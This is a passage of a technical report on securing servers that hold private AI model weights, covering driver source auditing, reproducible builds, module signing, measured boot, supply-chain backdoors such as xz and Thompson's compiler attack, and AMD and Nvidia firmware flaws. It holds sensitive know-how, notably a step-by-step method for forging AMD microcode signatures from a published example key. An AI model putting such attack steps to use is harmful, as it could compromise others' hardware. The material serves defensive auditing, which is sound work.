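OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among US researchers, summarises Nvidia's August guidance on Rowhammer. Nvidia recommends ECC together with an active IOMMU to protect host memory, and advises operators to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets. The IOMMU is off by default in BIOS settings, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), so an administrator should check that it is on. A driver update alone does not fix Rowhammer.

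The most reliable protection is to run only the private model on its accelerators, because all of these attacks require the attacker to run code on the same accelerator, or at least the same machine. The owner can restrict the accelerator's device files to the account that runs the serving program, so that a monitoring agent or another logged-in user cannot launch GPU programs. Where customers must share accelerators, Trail of Bits thought that the partitioning used by cloud providers probably prevented LeftoverLocals but had no conclusive evidence. AMD later issued separate fixes for leaks between virtual machines, so an owner should also test for those leaks.

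## Matching the published source to the software that runs

The Writer and Listener programs test whatever software is on the machine, but a source review covers only the published code, which may differ from what the machine runs. An auditor could read all of amdgpu, find nothing wrong, and still miss that a server's operator had compiled the driver with twenty extra lines that copy accelerator memory to disk.

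### From source code to a loaded module

For a kernel driver, matching the source to the running copy goes in this order:

1. Find out exactly which version the server runs.
2. Get the source for that version, including any patches that the Linux distribution added.
3. Build it on a separate machine, with the vendor's compiler version and settings if possible.
4. Compare the result with the vendor's binary, after removing the signature that Linux appends to the end of a module file.
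5. Sign the module with the owner's key and set the server's kernel to refuse modules without a trusted signature.
6. Record what the server loads at boot and compare it with the hash of the approved file.

An owner who runs their own build can skip the fourth step, because the vendor's binary is no longer on the server. The comparison matters to an owner who prefers the vendor's tested binary, and to anyone checking whether the vendor publishes the code it ships.

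The auditor first has to check which copy of the driver the kernel loaded, because a server can have more than one on disk. AMD's *Post-installation instructions* explains that "dkms status" prints the driver's version and build number on an AMD server. Its sample output for Debian 13 includes a note that the original modules exist, so the distribution's own amdgpu is still on the disk. On the Nvidia server, "modinfo" reads a file on disk, while /proc/driver/nvidia/version describes the module in memory.

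### What makes two builds differ

Two builds of the same source often differ for mundane reasons, and the Linux kernel documentation's *Reproducible builds* lists those that affect the kernel. The build writes the current time, the user's name and the machine's name into the kernel's version string. Debug information can include the path of the source folder. One security option uses a random seed to shuffle the fields inside kernel data structures, so both builds need the same seed. An uncommitted edit in the source folder changes the version label. Each of these differences can be removed with a setting, but an outsider must know the values the vendor used.

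Debian's *pkg-rocm-tools* (2025), a bug report about a small ROCm helper package, describes a typical mismatch. The package's manual page gave a default memory size of 60301 in one build and 60312 in the other, because the build script read the figure from the machine's RAM. The difference is harmless, but it changes the hash just as a back door would. To tell harmless differences from back doors, auditors use diffoscope, a program from the Reproducible Builds project that unpacks both files and shows where they differ.

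Large projects can remove nearly all such differences. According to Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*, Debian's rebuild service, which uses files that record the original build environment, reproduced over 98% of the packages for its next release in May 2026. A new package must now be reproducible to enter that release, according to Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026).

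### AMD's driver in two forms

The mainline version of amdgpu comes with the distribution's kernel, so the auditor has to rebuild that kernel and compare it with the distribution's binary. AMD says its own package, amdgpu-dkms, contains all the sources, some of them from upstream Linux, and builds every binary during installation. The package uses DKMS, which compiles the module on the server itself and recompiles it after each kernel update. There is no AMD binary to compare, but each server's compiler becomes part of the trusted computing base, and the compiled file may differ slightly between servers.

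The firmware comes in a separate package of binary blobs. The same repository offers a package called amdgpu-insecure-instinct-udev-rules, which lets users reach the driver without access control. It should not be on a server that holds private weights.

*A dive into the AMD driver workflow*, by George Hotz (writing as geohot), describes a mismatch he found in June 2023 between AMD's public driver code and its packaged driver. His consumer cards were crashing, and before complaining he had built the newest code in AMD's public driver repository. AMD then sent him a ROCm 5.6 driver archive that fixed the main fault, but asked him not to distribute it and did not say what the fault had been. He found that the public repository had not been updated since 19 April, and that the code he had built from it was the same as the old 5.5 package. He also found that AMD's packaged driver had three folders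 that the mainline kernel lacked.

Both versions appeared to be open source, yet for some weeks nobody outside AMD could have matched the working driver to public code. AMD now keeps a public amdgpu repository that contains the driver ROCm uses and the matching kernel. The auditor should still compare the source that the package puts in /usr/src with the repository at the same version, and ask AMD about any code found only in the package.

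### Rebuilding ROCm

AMD's build system, TheRock, can build all of ROCm from source. According to the *TheRock* README, a script downloads a fixed version of each component and applies patches, so an auditor should read the patched code. The auditor then chooses which accelerator family and components to build, and can leave out the profilers, debuggers and media libraries.

Two of TheRock's time-saving features are unsuitable for an audit. One downloads precompiled GPU programs for MIOpen, the neural network library, which would add binaries of unchecked origin to a build meant to avoid them. The other is a compiler cache, which reuses earlier results. AMD calls the cache's settings fiddly, and a mistake in them could make it return code that a different compiler produced.

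AMD provides its build environment, which is often the hardest part to reconstruct. *Dockerfiles for TheRock* describes the container recipes AMD uses for release builds, and AMD also publishes the finished containers. But AMD does not promise in either the README or *Build the ROCm Core SDK from source* that a rebuild will match its packages bit for bit. It recommends building from source only to people who need a custom build or contribute to ROCm.

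Debian's experience with its own ROCm packages suggests that a match would take work. Reproducible Builds compiles Debian packages twice under deliberately varied conditions and compares the results:

| Library | Version | Date of test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| rocRAND, random numbers | 5.7.1 | 28 August 2025 | builds differed |
| rocBLAS, matrix arithmetic | 6.4.3, experimental | 11 October 2025 | failed to build |
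| rocPRIM, basic parallel operations | 6.4.3 | 4 November 2025 | builds differed |
| rocThrust, parallel algorithms | 6.4.4 | 22 November 2025 | identical |

The figures come from Reproducible Builds' *rocrand*, *rocblas*, *rocprim* and *rocthrust* pages. They are a year old and cover Debian's builds of versions well before ROCm 10.0, so they do not measure AMD's releases. Debian also alters the code. According to its rocBLAS changelog, packagers removed references to GPU programs that break Debian's free-software rules, so Debian's rocBLAS cannot serve as a reference copy for AMD's.

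The practical course is to build ROCm from source, which removes the need to check whether AMD's binaries match it. The same applies to AMD's ready-made vLLM containers. A study by Oreofe Solarin of Case Western Reserve University, summarised by Reproducible Builds (2026), examined 2,000 GitHub repositories that contained a container recipe. Of these, 56% produced a working image, and 2.7% of those images, about 30, were reproducible without changes. Changes to the build configuration added 18.6 percentage points, leaving nearly four in five irreproducible. An owner who downloads a finished container will probably be unable to rebuild it exactly.

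Installing a rebuilt library does not guarantee that vLLM uses it. When a program starts, Linux looks for its libraries in several places, and the environment variable LD_LIBRARY_PATH can point it to another folder. In ROCm 10.0, AMD changed its installed packages so that ROCm's programs search their own folder before the variable's, but the archive version still gives the variable priority. Anyone who can edit the service's start-up settings could also preload a library, much as Gu and colleagues did to observe CUDA. The auditor should therefore list the libraries mapped into the running process, which Linux shows in /proc, and hash those files.

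### Nvidia's modules and the files without source

Nvidia publishes each release of its open modules on GitHub and as an archive on its download server, so an auditor can first check that the two agree. Comparing a build with the precompiled modules in Nvidia's installer is harder. According to the README for release 530.41.03, Nvidia produces the published source by processing code shared with its proprietary drivers, and any reasonably modern version of GCC or Clang can build it. Such a compiler is enough for a working module, but a bit-for-bit match needs Nvidia's exact compiler version and settings.

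Nvidia probably has a legitimate reason for this processing, since it has to remove whatever it doesn't want to release. But an internal tool generates the public source, and without a matching build, outsiders have to trust Nvidia that the shipped modules come from the same code. As with ROCm, an operator can remove this doubt for a given server by building the module and running it there.

Linux distributions can also change the driver's source before they package it. openSUSE ships a signed package of Nvidia's open driver, and the package's change log for June 2025 lists fixes from CachyOS, another distribution, for a new kernel. Someone auditing that package would have to read those patches as well as Nvidia's source.

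Nobody outside the vendors can rebuild the CUDA libraries or either company's firmware. An auditor can still hash the files and compare them with copies from the vendor's public server and from other customers. This comparison would expose a special version sent to a single victim, but it can't show whether a file is safe.

### Whose key signs the driver

Linux can refuse to load a driver that lacks a valid signature, but many kernels run in permissive mode by default. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel module signing facility*, a kernel in this mode loads an unsigned module, marks itself as tainted and labels the module with the letter E. With "module.sig_enforce=1" on its command line, the kernel loads only modules with a valid signature from a key it already holds. Secure Boot extends this protection to the steps before Linux starts. According to Red Hat's *Signing a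 kernel and modules for Secure Boot*, the machine's start-up firmware uses a database of public keys to check the boot loader, and the checks continue through the kernel to the driver.

The protection depends on where the private key is stored. AMD's installation documentation describes an installer that generates a signing key unique to the machine, because DKMS has to sign a new module after every kernel update. If the machine already has such a key, the package looks for the private half on the server. An intruder with administrator rights could then sign a malicious version of amdgpu, and the kernel would accept it. The Linux kernel documentation advises destroying the private key or moving it elsewhere, because malware could use it.

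It is better to build and sign the driver on a separate machine and copy only the finished module to the servers. Every server then runs the same file with the same hash, which makes the boot record much easier to check. AMD's *Secure Boot Configuration Guide* gives the commands for checking that Secure Boot is on, listing the enrolled keys and reading the signer's name from the amdgpu file.

Signatures make builds harder to reproduce, because an outsider can't produce the vendor's signature. *The last step to secure reproducible distribution kernels* (2026), a conference abstract by Linutronix kernel developer Thomas Weißschuh, describes how Linux distributions handle this. Debian uses a fixed private key, so only Debian can repeat the full build. NixOS turns module signatures off. Arch Linux generates a new key for every build and accepts that nobody can reproduce its kernel package.

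In an exchange quoted in *module* (Siewior, 2025), James Bottomley, another kernel developer, disputed that a fresh key prevents reproduction. He argued that anyone can read the public key from the running kernel and rebuild the core of the kernel exactly. That seems right for the core, but reproducing the module signatures still requires the private key. The kernel documentation describes a workaround in which the distribution publishes the signatures as separate files and a second build attaches them.

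Weißschuh (2026), in *module*, proposes dropping the signing key for modules that come with the kernel. The build would hash all of these modules and combine the hashes into a tree with a single hash at the top. The kernel would contain that top hash and check modules against it. Weißschuh posted a fifth version of the patches in May. If Linux adopts them, mainline amdgpu would benefit, but Nvidia's modules and AMD's DKMS package would presumably still need signatures, because people compile them separately from the kernel.

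### What the host records at boot

A signature check runs on the server and leaves little evidence for anyone elsewhere. An operator who controls the machine could turn the check off, load a changed driver, and turn the check back on. To detect this, the owner of the weights needs a record that the operator can't rewrite.

Most servers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with registers that software can add to but not set. To record a measurement m, which is the hash of a piece of software, the chip replaces a register's value r with hash(r ‖ m), where ‖ means concatenation. The final value depends on every measurement and their order. To hide an entry, an attacker would have to find a different sequence that gives the same result, which is infeasible with a modern hash function. Each boot stage measures the next, and the chip then signs the register values together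 with a random number from the verifier, so that nobody can replay an old report.

Linux can continue the record after start-up with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which hashes programs, libraries, kernel modules and firmware files as it loads them. The kernel hashes a module before running it, so a malicious driver cannot stop its own hash from being recorded. With a suitable policy, the list on the AMD server would include amdgpu and the firmware files it reads from disk, and the list on the Nvidia server would include nvidia.ko, libcuda and the GSP firmware. The owner compares each hash with those of the approved builds before releasing the key to the weights.

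This record covers only what the host loaded. It omits later changes in memory, such as those Quarkslab's exploit would make, and the firmware image in the accelerator's flash memory, which the host never reads. An accelerator that measures its own firmware can supply some of the missing information.

### The xz back door

A matching build can still contain a back door if the auditor starts from the wrong source. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins over SSH, the standard tool for remote access, took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz, a compression package that SSH servers on some Linux distributions load indirectly. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the right to publish its releases. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained code that let the holder of a secret key run commands on the machine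 without logging in.

The attacker hid the back door's malicious program in the public repository, disguised as damaged test files for the compressor. The script that unpacked it during a build was only in the release archive that distributions download, so anyone who compiled the code from the repository got a clean library. Release archives normally contain generated build scripts that the repository lacks, so one more difference attracted no attention.

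Reproducible builds would not have caught the xz backdoor, because two people compiling the same archive would have produced the same compromised library. Comparing the archive with the repository, or with freshly generated build scripts, would have exposed the malicious script. Checking AMD's driver package against its published hash is therefore not enough, because the package is itself a source archive. TheRock avoids the most direct form of this attack by fetching its components from repositories, but its optional precompiled GPU programs are binary files, the kind of file in which the xz attacker hid the payload.

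### Thompson's compiler and the second compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a deeper problem in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Suppose an attacker changes a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. A reader of the compiler's source would notice this, so the attacker adds a second change that makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles itself. The attacker compiles this version once and then restores the original source. Every compiler later built with the altered one still contains both changes, although they no longer appear in any source file.

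An auditor who compiled amdgpu with such a compiler would get a compromised driver from clean source. A colleague who repeated the build with the same compiler would get an identical driver, so reproducing the build would not reveal the problem. In practice the attack is fragile, because the hidden code has to keep recognising its target through years of changes to both programs. A simpler form occurred in 2015, when a tampered copy of Apple's developer tools, known as XcodeGhost, put malicious code into hundreds of iPhone apps whose developers had written nothing harmful.

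David A. Wheeler worked out a reply, diverse double-compiling, in the 2000s. It uses a second compiler of independent origin to check the first:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. The result has different machine code from the suspect binary but should behave in the same way.
2. Use that result to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the output with the suspect binary, which must have been compiled from that source by itself.

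If the two files are identical, the suspect compiler contains no code that isn't in its source, unless both compilers carry the same hidden code. The second compiler can be slow and old, as long as it is independent and can compile the source. Reproducible Builds reports an extreme example from Laurent Huberdeau's master's thesis, a C compiler that can be built from human-readable source files with any standard Unix command shell.

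The method requires the compiler's source, so the owner can use it to check the GPU compiler on the AMD server but not on the Nvidia server. On the AMD server, the owner can build AMD's fork of LLVM with GCC, use the result to compile the fork again, then repeat the process starting from Clang and compare the two final versions. On the Nvidia server, the owner can apply the test to GCC, which compiles the kernel modules. But Nvidia's compiler for GPU programs is closed, and no second compiler can show what it inserts. If the owner rebuilds NCCL there, they can read the library's source but can't check the compiler that produces its GPU code.

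Most owners can leave this test until last, because the missing release script, the stale repository and the signing key on the server are all much more likely to make an audit go wrong.

### The two servers, file by file

The table assumes that the owner builds on a separate machine and signs the modules there.

| Files | Rebuild | What stays on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AMD: kernel with mainline amdgpu | yes, and can compare with the distribution's binary | the compiler, unless double-compiled |
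| AMD: amdgpu-dkms | yes; AMD supplies no binary | that the packaged source matches the repository, until compared |
| AMD: HIP, ROCR-Runtime, rocBLAS, hipBLASLt, RCCL, compiler | yes, through TheRock | little, if the owner runs this build; AMD's own packages may not match it |
| AMD: PSP, MEC, SDMA and other firmware | no | all of it |
| Nvidia: nvidia.ko and nvidia-uvm.ko, release 595.71.05 | yes, but a match with Nvidia's binaries is doubtful | little in the modules, if the owner runs this build |
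| Nvidia: NCCL | yes, with Nvidia's compiler | the GPU code that the compiler generates |
| Nvidia: libcuda, libcudart, cuDNN, the load-time compiler | no | all of it |
| Nvidia: GSP, FSP, SEC2 and other firmware | no | all of it |
| Both: vLLM and PyTorch | yes | on Nvidia, the GPU code again |

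## Judging firmware that cannot be read

An owner who has rebuilt the driver and the libraries still runs AMD or Nvidia firmware that they cannot read. Indirect evidence about that firmware may come from a third party's private review of the source, source code the vendor published later, or researchers' reverse engineering of the binaries. The vendors' security bulletins also help, because they record flaws in firmware that the vendor had already signed.

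AMD's names make this evidence easy to misread. The PSP is the security processor in the accelerator, and the ASP, or AMD Secure Processor, is the one in the server's CPU. But AMD also calls the PSP the "AMD Secure Processor" in its bulletins on graphics products. Most of the public research concerns the security processor in the CPU.

### Google's review of the ASP

In May 2022 Google published a security review of the ASP in AMD's third-generation EPYC server CPUs, known as Milan. Members of Project Zero and Google Cloud's security team did the work with AMD's full cooperation, according to Forshaw, a Project Zero researcher. AMD gave them the ASP's source code, and production chips for trying hardware attacks. They focused on SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines, which also stops the hypervisor from tampering with the machines' memory. According to Tom's Hardware's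 *AMD, Google Partner in Unprecedented, EPYC Cybersecurity Effort*, they reviewed the design and code, wrote their own test programs and ran hardware tests.

The team found 19 flaws, ranging from incorrect use of cryptography to memory corruption in the ASP's firmware, and AMD fixed them. Milan had been on sale since 2021, so some of the flawed firmware had probably reached customers with a valid AMD signature.

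Google had good reason to examine the ASP carefully, because it sells confidential virtual machines and a failure in the ASP would break its promises to those customers. It also published a report, so outsiders can judge how thorough the work was. A company that owns model weights but buys only a few servers is unlikely to get the same access, and has to rely on a customer as large as Google to do the review well.

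The review covered one generation of one processor. Nobody appears to have published a comparable review of AMD's PSP or of Nvidia's GSP firmware. An owner also needs to know whether the reviewers read the version that is now running. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, started a programme called S.A.F.E. in 2023 to address this. An independent laboratory reads the vendor's source in private, then publishes a short report of its findings and a hash of the firmware it reviewed. An owner can compare that hash with the hash of the firmware on the server. Such a report is probably the most useful thing to request from a vendor that refuses to publish its source.

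### What has turned up in the ASP since

Researchers and AMD's own staff have kept finding flaws in the ASP. In February, AMD (2026) listed 19 CVEs for its EPYC processors, though not all concern the ASP. One is a use-after-free bug in the firmware behind SEV, which a malicious hypervisor could trigger while activating a virtual machine that had moved from another server. The same month, AMD (2026) disclosed a buffer overflow in the ASP bootloader of its desktop and laptop chips.

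Three notices in the following months concern the way the ASP works with the hardware around it:

- In April, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* described a missing check in the ASP's firmware on some Zen 5 products. An administrator could change how the chip routes reads and writes to devices, and so undermine the integrity of a confidential virtual machine.
- In May, AMD (2026) disclosed that certain registers in EPYC processors lacked a lock. An administrator could use them to reach the internal network that connects the chip's control registers, and potentially run code in the ASP.
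- In June, AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* summarised an attack in which the hypervisor turns off the coordination between the ASP and the CPU's caches. The ASP then copies old data from main memory, and the virtual machine loses recent changes.

Someone reading the ASP's source could have noticed the missing check behind the April flaw. A reviewer of that code alone would probably have missed the hardware settings that the May and June flaws depend on. All three matter for served weights because the attacker is the host's administrator or hypervisor, which SEV-SNP is meant to keep out.

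The ASP can also affect the boot record, because many AMD machines have no separate TPM chip and instead run a TPM as a program on the ASP. In its *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata*, AMD says it believes that a flaw in the public TPM reference code affects these firmware TPMs. An attacker could read data stored in the TPM or make it unavailable. The flaw got through even though anyone could have read the code. An owner who relies on the boot record should find out which kind of TPM the server has.

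### The source that AMD published

In August 2023 AMD published source code for the SEV firmware of its fourth-generation EPYC processors, known as Genoa. This part of the ASP's firmware creates confidential virtual machines, manages their keys and signs their attestation reports. AMD did not publish all of the ASP's software, which also includes a boot ROM built into the silicon and a bootloader.

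AMD offered the code for review. Outsiders can compile it but can't run the result on a production EPYC, because the ASP accepts only files signed by AMD. It also appears that no one has rebuilt AMD's signed file from the public source, so readers have to trust AMD that the two correspond. Of the four tests of auditability, the published code passes the reading test and fails, or has not yet passed, the other three.

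The source may still have led to findings. In August 2024 AMD issued a bulletin on three flaws, two of which involved the SEV firmware failing to restrict what a malicious hypervisor could overwrite. AMD credited them to Tom Dohrmann, an independent researcher. A person can find errors like these by reading how firmware handles each request. The timing is consistent with Dohrmann having worked from the source, but doesn't prove it.

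AMD has separately released openSIL, firmware that runs on the CPU's ordinary cores and sets up the CPU and its connections when a server starts. AMD put the version for Turin, its fifth-generation EPYC, on GitHub in 2025, according to 3mdeb's *Porting Gigabyte MZ33-AR1 server board with AMD Turin CPU to coreboot* (2025). 3mdeb is a company that works on coreboot, an open-source replacement for a server's start-up firmware. OpenSIL contains none of the ASP's firmware, and AMD has published no source for the PSP in its accelerators.

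### Taking the binaries apart

The ASP starts before the CPU's cores and controls when they are released. AMD had published binary files for starting Turin, but 3mdeb's *AMD PSP blob analysis on Gigabyte MZ33-AR1 Turin system* (2025) reports that they were not enough to make the ASP release the cores on 3mdeb's board. The engineers had to insert coreboot into the board maker's own firmware image, then analysed the ASP's files to find out what was missing. Such work can list the files, their types and their versions, but establishing what each program does takes much longer.

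In 2019 Robert Buhren and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin analysed the ASP's firmware on first-generation EPYC processors and found a flaw in how it verified signed files. The flaw let them run their own code on the ASP and extract the key a chip uses to prove its identity. An attacker with that key could impersonate a genuine AMD machine and receive secrets meant for it. In 2021 the group got past the signature check on three generations of chips by briefly lowering the ASP's supply voltage while its boot ROM was running, which made the processor skip or corrupt an instruction.

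Researchers have published much less about the accelerator's PSP. Mahdi Braik, who works on a security team at Apple, reported a flaw in the PSP's operating system that AMD disclosed in May 2026. AMD did not describe how Braik found it.

On the Nvidia side, Gu and colleagues inferred the roles of several on-chip processors from traces and patents. Hobbyists got further with an older Nvidia chip, the one in the Nintendo Switch. It contains a small security controller from the Falcon family, which Nvidia also used in its GPUs. In 2021 the hobbyists published an account of how they had run their own code in the controller's most privileged mode by exploiting programs that Nvidia had signed. That November, Nvidia disclosed that a user with elevated rights could generate valid microcode for controllers in its GPUs and Tegra chips. Hopper and Blackwell use newer controllers, so the attack does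 not carry over directly to the example server.

Researchers rarely publish failed attempts to break firmware, so a lack of published attacks on the PSP or the GSP could mean that the code is good or that few people have looked. Reverse engineering that finds something is much better evidence.

### How the signature check itself can fail

The owner's confidence in closed firmware depends on the chip rejecting files that the vendor didn't sign. AMD's CPUs failed to do that for microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor that carry out its machine code. A CPU leaves the factory with microcode in read-only memory and can load signed patches when it starts. Researchers at Google found that an administrator could make the CPU accept a forged patch, and AMD disclosed the flaw as CVE-2024-56161 in February 2025. The faulty check was in the CPU's own patch loader, not in the ASP or the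 PSP.

Google's researchers published the cause in March 2025. A signature covers a short digest of a file, and it is safe only if nobody can construct another file with the same digest. AMD computed the digest with AES-CMAC, a function designed for two parties who share a secret key *k*. It splits the file into 16-byte blocks M₁ to Mₙ, starts from C₀ = 0, and encrypts each block together with the previous result:

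Cᵢ = Eₖ(Cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Mᵢ)

Here Eₖ is encryption with the key *k*, and ⊕ is bitwise XOR. The last step also mixes in a constant derived from *k*, and its result is the digest.

Every CPU has to contain *k* in order to check a patch, so the key was never going to stay secret. AMD had also used the same key from the first Zen generation to the fourth, and it was an example key printed in a NIST publication. Anyone who knows *k* can run the calculation backwards as well as forwards:

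1. Write a malicious patch and leave one block, Mⱼ, free.
2. Calculate forwards from the start of the file to get Cⱼ₋₁.
3. Take the digest of a genuine patch and calculate backwards from the end of the file to get Cⱼ.
4. Set Mⱼ = Dₖ(Cⱼ) ⊕ Cⱼ₋₁, where Dₖ is decryption.

The malicious file now has the same digest as the genuine patch, so AMD's signature on the genuine patch is valid for it too. The attacker can forge the public key included in each patch the same way, because the CPU identifies that key by its digest. The researchers demonstrated the flaw with a patch that made the CPU's random number instruction always return 4.

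The loader used a published example key, which someone reading its source would have had a good chance of spotting. AMD kept that source closed the whole time the design was in production, from 2017 until AMD's fix at the end of 2024.

AMD rated the flaw 7.2 out of 10 because an administrator who loads malicious microcode can break the confidentiality and integrity of a confidential virtual machine under SEV-SNP. AMD sent fixes for most server CPUs to manufacturers in mid-December 2024, about seven weeks before the disclosure. It added Zen 5 to the affected products only in April 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 5 CPUs also affected by microcode vulnerability* lists Turin servers among them. A virtual machine can confirm the fix through its attestation report. On Genoa, for example, the owner should release the weights only if the report shows SEV firmware 1.55.40 or later.

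The open driver does not show how the PSP computes its digests, so an owner should ask AMD which hash function and key length it uses. AMD could answer in one line, and doing so would help attackers very little.

In November 2026 AMD published a notice on a further signature flaw, CVE-2026-74127, in the boot ROM of the security processor in Zen and Zen+ chips. These are old CPUs, so "PSP" in the notice's title means the ASP. TousLesDrivers.com's *AMD publie une trentaine de bulletins de sécurité en novembre 2026* (2026) lists the notice. Boot ROM code is part of the silicon, so a vendor usually can't replace it.

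A vendor can also lose control of a signing key. In February 2022 the criminal group Lapsus$ stole about a terabyte of data from Nvidia. The group published certificates that Nvidia had used to sign Windows drivers, and other criminals signed malware with them. Lapsus$ also claimed to have taken source code for drivers and firmware. Nobody has reported stolen firmware keys, but some attackers may have read code that Nvidia's customers can't.

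### Notices without a CVE number

AMD publishes some important notices about the ASP without assigning a CVE number, so an owner who follows only the CVE catalogue will miss them. AMD's bulletin index, *Security is a Priority*, lists an August 2025 bulletin on physical attacks that bypass secure boot in the ASP's boot ROM.

A year later, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) reported that academic researchers could potentially run their own code on the ASP. The attack needs physical access, and AMD considers it outside SEV-SNP's threat model. AMD still released mitigations as "defense-in-depth" for its main EPYC server lines in November and December 2025, eight or nine months before publishing the notice.

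Whether the exclusion is acceptable depends on who controls physical access to the server. A company with its own locked machine room can treat physical attacks as a separate problem, but a company that rents the server has to trust the provider's technicians. These notices give renters a concrete reason to ask who can open the server.

AMD did not raise the bootloader's security version in the Milan fix, so a key service whose attestation policy checks only that number can't distinguish a fixed machine from an unfixed one. AMD lists a separate flag for the mitigation, bit 5 of the platform information.

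AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes how Muyan Shen of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whom AMD also credits for the code-execution report, combined three known flaws to run unsigned bootloaders on Milan. In one of them, CVE-2021-26315, the boot ROM did not check encrypted firmware files thoroughly enough after decrypting them. AMD calls the combined attack a legacy attack that it mitigated in 2021, and says it is impossible from firmware package MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards.

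An owner can reasonably accept this for a current server. But on a Milan machine with older firmware, nothing the ASP reports can be trusted, because the attacker may have replaced the software that produces the reports. AMD doesn't say in the notice whether someone who can write to the flash chip could put the old firmware back. AMD lists no fixed version for one line of workstation CPUs, Threadripper PRO 59x5 WX, and recommends protecting the flash chip from unauthorised changes.

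### How flaws in AMD's accelerator firmware become public

AMD disclosed 21 flaws in its graphics and accelerator products on 12 May 2026. At least nine were in software that runs on the PSP. The table lists the ones that most clearly affect Instinct accelerators.

| Component | What an attacker could do | Accelerators | Fix released |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSP (CVE-2023-31317) | read or write protected memory, possibly run code | MI210, MI250 | September 2025 |
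| PSP's operating system (CVE-2022-23817) | read and write its memory from a malicious trusted application | MI210, MI250 | September 2025 |
| PSP (CVE-2023-31316) | change what the video firmware executes | MI210, MI250 | April 2025 |
| PSP's system-on-chip driver (CVE-2025-66664) | read beyond a buffer from an administrator's account | MI300X | December 2024 |
| same driver, same flaw | same | MI210, MI250 | September 2025 |
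| Remote-management firmware (CVE-2024-21950) | read a small amount of memory | MI300 series | none planned |

AMD plans no fix for the last flaw because it is in boot code that the factory locks permanently. AMD scores the flaw 1.8 out of 10 and says this firmware holds no GPU data to expose. That claim is believable, but only AMD can check it.

The year in a CVE number is the year someone reserved it. Two of the 21 numbers date from 2021 and two from 2022, so AMD had known about some of these problems for four years or more. AMD shipped a fix for CVE-2025-54511 on one professional graphics card in June 2022, almost four years before it told the public about the problem.

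AMD releases fixes before explaining them, so that attackers don't learn of a flaw while customers are still exposed. This works for owners who install every update, but not when products get their fixes at different times. AMD's bulletin index lists CVE-2022-23817, the flaw that Braik reported, in an August 2024 bulletin on desktop and laptop processors. The MI210 and MI250 got their fix 13 months later, so anyone who studied the earlier bulletin had a year to try the flaw on AMD's accelerators.

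The shared CVE number also suggests that the ASP and the PSP run some of the same code. If so, Google's review and the published SEV source are indirectly useful for auditing the accelerator, and every new ASP flaw is a reason to ask AMD whether the PSP is affected.

AMD's staff found 16 of the 21 flaws and outsiders reported the other five. Two of those five were in Windows utilities, and two were in the driver that divides an accelerator among virtual machines, whose source code AMD has published. Only Braik's was in closed firmware. Outsiders mostly report flaws where they can read the code. In September 2026, for example, two researchers at the security company SecMate reported a null-pointer flaw in AMD's Linux GPU driver, according to SecurityWeek's *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*. For flaws in the PSP, owners depend on how hard AMD looks and how much it discloses. The 16 internal findings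 are mildly encouraging about both.

Other bulletins are relevant to the earlier guess that any firmware on the chip might reach the weights. In August 2025 AMD disclosed that a virtual machine could write to a control register of the JPEG decoder and then read and write the memory of the host and of other virtual machines. In February, AMD (2026) reported that debug code was still active in the video decoder's firmware. The May bulletin includes a flaw that could let a privileged attacker make some graphics cards' power-management firmware leak data into main memory. None of these components needs access to a language model, and an owner who doesn't use the decoders should ask AMD whether they can be left switched off on the server.

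### The Radeon RX 7000 updates

In October 2026 AMD's policy of releasing fixes before disclosure led to a firmware update with no explanation of the flaw. *Own a Radeon RX 7000 Card?* (Schroth, 2026) reports that Sapphire, which makes graphics cards with AMD's chips, posted firmware updaters for eight cards in the Radeon RX 7000 series and labelled them as security updates. Gigabyte did the same. On 13 October TweakPC's *AMD schweigt weiter zur Radeon-Lücke und verteilt trotzdem Updates* reported AMD's reply that it deliberately provides firmware before disclosure and knew of no attacks that used the flaw. AMD did not name the affected component or the severity. Card makers cited notice 6023, which was not on AMD's website, and TousLesDrivers.com was still waiting for it in November.

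Users reported that ASRock's firmware version 1.0.5 had disabled some Radeon RX 7900 XT and XTX cards, and ASRock replaced it with 1.0.6 without publishing a list of changes, as Tom's Hardware's *ASRock quietly rolls out new firmware after disastrous previous update* reported on 11 November.

These are consumer cards, and nothing published so far links the flaw to the Instinct accelerators. But the owner of the AMD server could face the same choice over its flash image, between leaving an unknown flaw in place and running a new closed program because AMD signed it. With eight accelerators in the machine, it is sensible to update one spare accelerator or server first and repeat the leak tests on it before updating the rest.

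AMD's November bulletins were at least detailed, but TousLesDrivers.com counted about 30 of them, with more than 150 CVE numbers. It noted that AMD had fixed most of the graphics flaws in driver releases from the spring and summer. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports more than 200 flaws across Intel and AMD, some without a fix yet, including critical ones in the software for TDX, Intel's equivalent of SEV-SNP. The TDX flaws concern the Nvidia server, whose host has Intel processors. No owner can investigate 200 flaws a month by hand. A practical rule is to install the vendor's current firmware bundle on a schedule and individually investigate only flaws in the security processors, memory isolation and attestation.

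### Nvidia's bulletins

Nvidia normally publishes a driver bulletin together with the fixed release, as it did for the two flaws Quarkslab found. Attackers can therefore learn of a flaw on the same day customers get the fix, so an owner of the Nvidia server has to install updates within days. An AMD owner who updates regularly may be protected months before the explanation appears.

AMD's bulletins are more useful than Nvidia's for judging firmware. They often name the on-chip component, list the first fixed version for each product, and record who found the flaw. Nvidia ships the GSP firmware inside its driver package and lists most flaws under the driver as a whole. When a bulletin attributes a flaw only to the Linux driver, a reader often can't tell whether the fault was in the published modules or in closed firmware. An auditor can compare the published source from before and after the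 fix. If nothing relevant changed, the flaw was probably in the closed part.

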